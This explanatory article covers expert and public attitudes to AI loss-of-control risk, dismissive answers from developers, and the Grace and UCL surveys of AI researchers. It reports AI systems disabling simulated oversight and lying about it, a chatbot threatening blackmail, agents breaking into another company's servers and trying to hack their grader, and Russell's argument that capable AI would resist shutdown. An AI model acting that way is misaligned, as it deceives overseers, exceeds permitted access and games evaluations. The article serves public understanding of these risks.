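# Public and expert attitudes to AI risk, and why some AI developers dismiss questions about loss of control

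## What is asked about loss of control, and what counts as dismissing it

Much of the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is about how people will stay in charge of machines if the machines become more capable than people. AI researchers and companies have often replied that this question is silly, premature or a distraction from more urgent problems. Such replies were common among leading researchers in the 2010s. By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were saying in public that the danger is real, while other executives, some officials and some academics denied it.

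The feared outcome is usually called loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An ordinary malfunction does not qualify. For example, the report describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user. Nobody intended that output, but the developer could still retrain or withdraw the chatbot. The report also excludes a slower process in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own influence fades, without any system working against them.

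Loss of control partly overlaps with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Terrorists who used an obedient AI system to design a pandemic would create an existential risk with no loss of control, and engineers might lose control of a system that does great damage without threatening the species. The gravest scenarios usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, though some warnings assume much less capable AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of taking over the internet. Work on preventing such outcomes is called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour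 match what people intend.

Insiders often give a single number for their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, informally called P(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Amodei. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some speakers mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A figure without a date could also cover ten years or a thousand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, gives 10% to 20%, yet told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers show roughly how worried a person is, but they are very poor measurements of the danger.

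### The argument for concern

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the basic argument in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argues that engineers cannot write down everything people care about, so the objective they give a machine is at least partly wrong. The machine selects whatever actions best achieve that objective. If the operators switch it off or rewrite its goal, the original objective goes unmet, so plans that keep the operators from interfering will tend to score better. Only a sufficiently capable machine could find and carry out such a plan, but it would not need to fear death to do so, because staying in operation is a useful step towards almost any goal. Greater intelligence would not repair the goal by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence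 can go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

AI systems have already learned wrong goals in experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that they were correct without making them more accurate. Neither system resisted human control, but models in other laboratory tests came closer to the feared behaviour. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", they disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done, although the instruction explains much of this behaviour.

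Russell's argument describes a real catastrophe only if AI systems also have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and the opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Experts disagree about each of these conditions. A person can accept Russell's argument and still think the risk is low, for example because they expect monitoring to catch bad behaviour early. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

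### Who the experts are

Reports of what "experts" believe combine groups who know different things. Academic machine-learning researchers understand how the systems learn, but many have given little thought to loss of control in particular. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that his focus was purely scientific for most of a career that began in 1986, and that he thought it was good that some people studied AI safety while he worked on other things. Engineers at AI companies see how the largest models behave before the public does, and their pay depends on those models. Safety researchers have studied the problem most closely, but people who already found it alarming were probably the most likely to take it up, so widespread worry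 among them is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Executives see internal results and set the pace of the work, but they also speak for firms that sell products and face regulators. Professional forecasters have scored records of accuracy, which the other groups mostly lack. Those records are based largely on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and the accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

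People also move between these groups. Hinton was an academic who worked for Google and then left to speak freely, and Bengio now works on safety. A claim such as "developers dismiss the risk" means little unless it specifies which group and which year.

### A test for dismissive answers

People dismiss a question about risk when they reject it without addressing what was asked. A reasoned sceptic thinks the risk is low and gives arguments that address the question. Readers can tell dismissal from reasoned scepticism by checking whether the speaker addresses the question, gives a reason, and says what would change their mind.

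Suppose a journalist asks an engineer how the company would stop a system that was more capable than its staff and had begun to work against them, and the engineer replies, "You've been watching too many films. Our models help doctors read scans, and I'd rather talk about that." The engineer has guessed where the worry comes from and described a use for the product. Both statements could be true, but the engineer hasn't said how anyone would stop the system. Later evidence couldn't show that the engineer was wrong about the danger either, because the reply makes no testable claim about it.

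An engineer might instead answer the same question, "I think it's very unlikely. Our agents still lose track of what they're doing on jobs that take more than a few days, and they run on machines only we can reach, with a separate program checking what they send out. If one of them worked alone for a month and hid part of that from the checker, I'd be worried." This engineer may be quite wrong, since agents improve quickly and the checking program may be weaker than it sounds. But the engineer talks about stopping the system, gives reasons that an outsider could examine, and describes an observation that would count against the answer.

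The test is about how people answer, so someone whose low estimate of the risk is correct can still give a dismissive reply. Some parts of the test should also count more than others. Few people in a short television interview volunteer what would change their minds, so silence on that point is weak evidence on its own, but changing the subject when pressed is harder to excuse. The same test applies to people who are alarmed. Bengio thinks that being certain of doom is as closed-minded as ridiculing other people's views as science fiction. He began his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by saying that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry.

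### A short history of the question

People have asked about loss of control for about as long as there have been computers. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". The New Statesman has since presented that passage alongside Hinton's warnings. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's remark about turning off the power at strategic moments, an option that gave him little comfort. Less than a decade after Turing's talk, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them.

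I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to think that the change might come fast. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. People would then have no need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that raises the question of loss of control again.

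Concern about losing control of AI reached a wide public in 2014 and 2015. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made a detailed case for taking the risk seriously, and Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates voiced concern around the same time. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. By 2019 Russell had come across dozens of their counter-arguments in articles and at conferences. He considered many of them denial, but he was not a neutral judge, since he had written a book arguing the other side.

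Hinton had long thought that machine intelligence could not surpass a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* reports that in May 2023, after resigning from Google, he said he had expected smarter-than-human AI to be 30 to 50 years away or more but no longer did. Fortune (2023) quoted him as telling an interviewer, "I have suddenly switched my views." Part of his reasoning was that digital systems calculate exactly and one computer can pass what it has learned to another at enormous speed, while human speech carries about 39 bits a second.

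Bengio has described in more detail how he changed his mind. He had read Russell's book before its publication in 2019 and understood its argument about misaligned machines, but human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries" away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He also assumed that future AI would be so unlike current methods that nobody could usefully design safety measures for it yet. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its failures had, and GPT-4 showed further progress in reasoning. He now estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He signed an open letter that asked for more caution about systems beyond GPT-4, and in May 2023 he and Hinton both signed a one-sentence statement on extinction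 risk.

Both researchers changed their minds mainly because they came to expect the technology sooner. Turing's and Russell's reasoning had been available all along, and Bengio had even accepted it in the abstract. This suggests that at least some of the earlier indifference rested on a belief that the technology was far away, which ChatGPT called into question. We can't tell from two famous reversals how many colleagues reasoned the same way, and many researchers watched the same systems improve without changing their minds.

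Company leaders changed their views later, and on the narrower question of how to respond. Amodei had spoken of serious risks for years, but he thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Events in the summer of 2026 changed his view. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's models broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar intrusions by their own models, and that some observers noted that people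 had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable, as employees of AI companies had in an open letter in July. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Later that month company heads took the warning to the United Nations, where Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly (AsiaOne, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*). Bengio told the Security Council that the companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

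Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that much of this AI runs on, took the opposite line that same month. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, reported that Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suggested that those giving the warnings had ulterior motives. The 0% figure referred only to the world ending by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that only weeks earlier Huang had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control.

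## The largest surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best-known attempt to measure how common Hinton's and Huang's opinions are among AI researchers. Katja Grace leads it at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Her team ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions each time.

The newest published results are from 2023. In June 2026, AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the survey's main extinction question and still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers. Those researchers answered in October 2023, almost three years before the break-ins that changed Amodei's mind about slowing down.

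### How the survey works

Grace's team sends its surveys to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. Most of these venues are conferences, because machine-learning researchers publish most of their work there. In 2016 and 2022 the team used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 it added three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

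*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 wave of the survey. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Messages to 1,607 of these bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. The 2022 wave had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

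The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, because people who worry about AI might be keener than others to fill in a survey about its dangers. But the emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier waves of the survey, so a curious recipient could have worked out that it would ask about risk.

The team also offered people $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for taking part. It first made this offer to a random 5% of the list and offered nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes, so $50 gave busy researchers with no interest in the subject some reason to respond. Everyone also received an announcement beforehand and several reminders afterwards.

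Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the team compare different wordings of the same question. Everyone received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

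Near the end, each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction. About half received the main version: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which makes it a question about loss of control. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the main version. Respondents could enter any percentage.

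### What researchers answered in 2023

The 1,321 people who answered the main version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, and a few high answers can pull the mean well above it. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean would be 16.3%. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would stay the same.

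In the real survey, too, a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean to about three times the median. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but it can give a false impression of agreement. The middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 percentage points, yet newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as if they had agreed on that number.

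In a 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave the results for each wording:

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
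| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. The lowest figures come from the first question, probably because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and so had to think about the good ones too.

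The median estimate for extinction caused by human inability to control AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. These medians are inconsistent, because the first outcome is a case of the second and can't be more likely. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question, but two random groups of researchers shouldn't differ in this direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2022 respondents gave the same two medians. Naming a mechanism may have made extinction easier to imagine, and some people may have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. The 10% figure is the survey's most direct measure of concern about loss of control, but it is probably somewhat inflated.

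About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. A researcher who talks enthusiastically about AI in public may therefore also think it has at least a 5% chance of ending extremely badly.

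Researchers were more worried about several other risks than about AI systems with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of those asked, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make things such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system whose goals were "not set right" ranked seventh by extreme concern. The answers don't show whether people rated a scenario highly because it seemed likely or because it seemed disastrous.

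The team also showed some respondents a summary of Russell's argument about badly specified objectives. In 2023, 54% of them called the problem Russell described very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today. In other words, many researchers accepted the argument and still saw no reason to change what they were working on, much as Bengio had in 2019.

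Respondents were also doubtful about a later step in the argument, that AI systems would try to gain power. They rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. For example, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. Much of the disagreement about loss of control may be about this step, because a system that surprises its operators is much less dangerous if it doesn't also try to gain power over them.

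Of the 671 people the team asked, 55% said that other people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". On a separate question, a majority gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome like extinction. The two opinions are compatible, since someone can have bad reasons for a sensible worry, and many of the concerns that respondents had in mind may have had nothing to do with extinction. But a researcher who holds both could easily dismiss a journalist's question about risk by correcting a misunderstanding, without mentioning their own estimate of the risk.

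### Changes between the waves

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The medians on the two extinction questions asked in both 2022 and 2023 also stayed the same, at 5% for the main version and 10% for the loss-of-control version. The mean for the main version went from 15.7% to 16.2%.

This stability is surprising because expectations about timing changed a lot. In 2022, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. Just over a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 2047. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, the typical respondent expected it sooner but kept the same estimate of the risk. On the question about long-run outcomes, however, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 sample was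 far smaller, so there is some reason for caution about these declines.

Researchers' opinions changed more on what to do. In 2016, 49% thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, and by 2023, 70% did. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys.

A minority of the researchers favoured slower AI progress in 2023. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a pace slower than the current one and 38% chose a faster one. That may have changed. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but the two surveys' questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

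### Whether the questions push people towards alarm

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

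Dietterich is right about the question on long-run outcomes. An answer of 5% there means 5% if such machines arrive, so someone who doubts that they ever will should give a lower figure for the overall risk. But the three extinction questions don't contain that assumption, and their medians were just as high. The more general complaint, that asking about extinction at all makes it seem like a real possibility, is harder to answer. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. This only partly answers the complaint, because everyone who gave a probability of extinction had just read a question that mentioned it.

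Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions described no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction and didn't make clear what the AI could do or when. He also thought such vague talk was a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Vagueness is a weakness, because two people who both answer 5% may be imagining different events. But it doesn't obviously raise the estimates, since the loss-of-control version of the question was the most specific about the cause and produced the highest ones. In answer to the worry about distraction, Grace said that at least one survey on the subject is worth having, and that the different concerns "all add together" as reasons for care.

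Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then add bias on purpose. The team also registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data, which makes it harder to tamper with the results unnoticed. Funders may still have affected which topics got a survey.

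Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the list of venues for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there may well be less concerned about extinction and more concerned about present harms. The answers hardly changed when the team went from two venues to six, but all six publish mainly technical work. The results therefore describe people who publish technical AI research and shouldn't be generalised to everyone who studies AI.

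### The 85% who didn't answer

Any survey can suffer from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and so may never have opened the survey.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly reworded version of the main extinction question was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The survey also took place more than two years later, but most of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

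AI Impacts replies first that a 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are invited, and a 2025 University College London survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. The defence is weak because a sample can be biased even when its response rate is typical.

The team also used public information to compare 369 people who answered with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work, had guessed that the survey would attract junior people. But seniority made little difference to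 the answers. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked at them separately because researchers with a strong interest in AI risk might well be more likely to respond. For these respondents, the topic had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", perhaps because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried think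 about it more.

This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the 5% median, though they could still have raised the mean. It doesn't rule out a milder bias, in which researchers who find the topic silly delete the email. AI Impacts knows of a few people who avoided the survey because of their opinions, and Dietterich was evidently one. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything, though they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

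About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with that opinion were roughly 1.4 times as likely to respond as their colleagues, the true share among everyone invited would be only about half. Response rates differed by that much between senior and junior authors, so the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk may not hold. For the true share to be as low as a quarter, however, the more concerned group would have to be about four times as likely to respond. That is a far bigger difference than any the team measured, and a vague invitation and a $50 payment are unlikely to have produced it. It is therefore quite safe to say that at least a large minority of researchers saw a serious risk in 2023.

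### Skipped questions

The question about extinction within 100 years got answers from 655 of the 2,778 respondents because only about a quarter of them saw that version. The rest saw one of two other versions. Some readers wrongly concluded that most people had refused to answer. About 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, and 97% answered the question about long-run outcomes. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

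In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also considered a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% of people left early and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%. Selective dropout therefore doesn't explain the 2023 result. The objection would have had more force in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

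### What people mean by 5%

People who rarely work with small probabilities may answer "5%" when they only mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues discuss an example from Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other group's by a factor of nearly a million.

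Grace doubts that AI researchers made the same mistake. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10% or much more, and it would be strange if they were all trying to enter a tiny fraction. She adds that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher numbers.

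Her argument makes it unlikely that most respondents meant a minuscule probability, but it doesn't show that 5% was a careful estimate. Adding a 100-year limit to the question didn't change the median, which suggests that many people chose a round number to mean "small but not negligible" and would have given the same answer to a range of similar questions. Basing a calculation on the difference between 5% and 3% would be a mistake.

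It is also unclear which outcome respondents had in mind. The extinction questions also cover disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe", so someone who sees a 50% chance of humanity surviving under the permanent control of machines could answer 50% without expecting anyone to die. Grace suspects that respondents gave only a small part of their probability to literal extinction, since some wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated what the researchers had said.

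### Whether anyone can forecast this

Respondents know about AI, but there is no evidence that they are good at predicting its long-term effects. Their forecasts of AI milestones depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take before high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being possible, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability that it would be possible within a given number of years, and their answers implied 34 years. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about machines that could do every task, but 2116 when it was about machines that could do every occupation. These achievements are nearly the same, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

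The respondents who had thought little about the subject help to show that the sample isn't full of campaigners. But someone who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines before has no special insight into whether they will be dangerous. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and the team didn't ask them to justify their numbers.

Grace largely accepts this, but defends the survey on other grounds. The survey shows that some people who work in AI did worry about existential risk in 2023, whether or not their estimates were accurate. This matters because people have often said that nobody in the field worries about it, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Grace also argues that governments have to guess at a technology's benefits and harms when they decide whether to regulate it or speed it up, and that a large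 group of fairly well-informed people may guess better than whoever happens to be in charge.

Dietterich would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail. Grace doesn't disagree, since she calls the survey answers rough estimates and thinks the best response to them is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the dangers.

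## Why other evidence on expert concern looks different

Another large survey of AI researchers seems to contradict Grace's. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of those who answered mentioned existential risk. In Grace's survey the year before, more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a similarly bad outcome.

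On this basis, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But the UCL team had asked people for their chief worry, whereas Grace's team had asked how likely a disaster was. Someone can see a real chance of extinction and still worry more about something else. Support for action is also a separate question, because people who agree about a danger often disagree about what to do.

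### How the UCL team got its figure

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe the survey in full. They took names from a public archive of research papers, partly because people in companies and government also post their work there. They found 165,226 people who had written papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing. They emailed 99,516 of them, selected at random, and offered no payment.

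The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited. The team analysed the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent form. That is about 4% of those invited, presumably the source of AI Impacts' figure for this survey. The 7.6% is the fairer comparison with Grace's 15%, since both include people who didn't finish.

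O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, but it isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the share who named existential risk. Their sample was also broader than Grace's, as it included social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who use it as a tool. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations.

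The question about worries got 3,718 answers. The team tried sorting them with software, found it unhelpful, and then sorted them by hand, with Karanam doing most of the work. The most common category was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). "Alignment and control", a separate category from existential risk, accounted for 4.0%.

Readers can't simply add these percentages, because the team could put one answer into as many as three categories, and the figures for all the categories total about 137%. Five categories might contain fears about loss of control: existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five would cover between 4% of answers, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 12%, if they didn't overlap at all.

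Even the upper figure probably overstates how many researchers put loss of control first. One answer under "alignment and control" was about people using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it served their interests, which could describe a faulty system for approving loans. The 3.4% figure, however, understates how many put a catastrophe first. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pandemic would probably have been counted under malicious use, although that is an existential risk too. Still, only a small minority put loss of control first.

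### How a serious risk can come second

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 60% chance that criminals or governments use it to do serious harm. This researcher would be in the majority in Grace's survey who put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. But the same person may well write "misuse" when the UCL survey asks for one worry, and so be counted among the 97% who didn't mention existential risk.

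The two surveys agree more than their headlines suggest. Grace's respondents ranked their concerns in a similar order, with false information well above AI systems that have the wrong goals.

A good objection to this explanation is that extinction would be so much worse than ordinary misuse that even a 5% chance of it should come first. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a 60% chance of a misuse disaster that kills a million people amounts to 600,000. Anyone who ranked worries by expected deaths would therefore put extinction first. If researchers believed their own estimates, it is hard to see why so few of them named it.

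Perhaps many of them didn't believe those estimates very firmly, as the round numbers in Grace's survey suggested. People also rarely rank their worries by expected deaths. Someone can believe there is a real chance of nuclear war in their lifetime and still say that their health or rent worries them most. People tend to worry about things that are close, familiar and already happening, as fake videos and job losses were in 2024. The UCL result is good evidence of what worried researchers, but weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

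O'Donovan and colleagues make the stronger claim that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. The survey didn't define AGI, a disputed term that usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual work. A researcher who expects AI to reach that level doesn't see it as a normal technology in every sense, even if their main worry about it is an ordinary one.

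Researchers who thought AGI inevitable also had different worries from those who didn't. They were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% compared with 10%). This fits with what changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. But even among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, about 95% gave an answer other than existential risk or alignment.

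The UCL team also criticises Grace's survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and for hiding how uncertain and varied their opinions are. An open question lets people with no settled view answer without giving a number, but people answer with whatever comes to mind first, so a risk they consider serious but seldom think about will rarely come up.

### What researchers want done

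The probability a person gives for a disaster, or the risk that worries them most, doesn't determine what they want done. Just as a homeowner who thinks a fire very unlikely still buys insurance, a researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance might support strict rules. A colleague who gives it a 30% chance might oppose a pause in one country because other countries would carry on.

The UCL respondents were mostly optimistic about AI: 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Yet two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, and more than 65% wanted some limit on companies' use of publicly available text and images for training. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, also reports that researchers thought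 it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

Optimism and concern often go together, as they did in Grace's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Support for accountability is different from support for slowing AI down, since a researcher could want to hold developers responsible for biased hiring software without fearing a loss of control over AI.

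### What a 21.5% chance of catastrophe means

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities" in that period, about four times the median that Grace's respondents gave for extinction with no time limit.

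The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. This clears up disagreements caused by misread definitions and lets experts disagree with famous colleagues without having to do so in person. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

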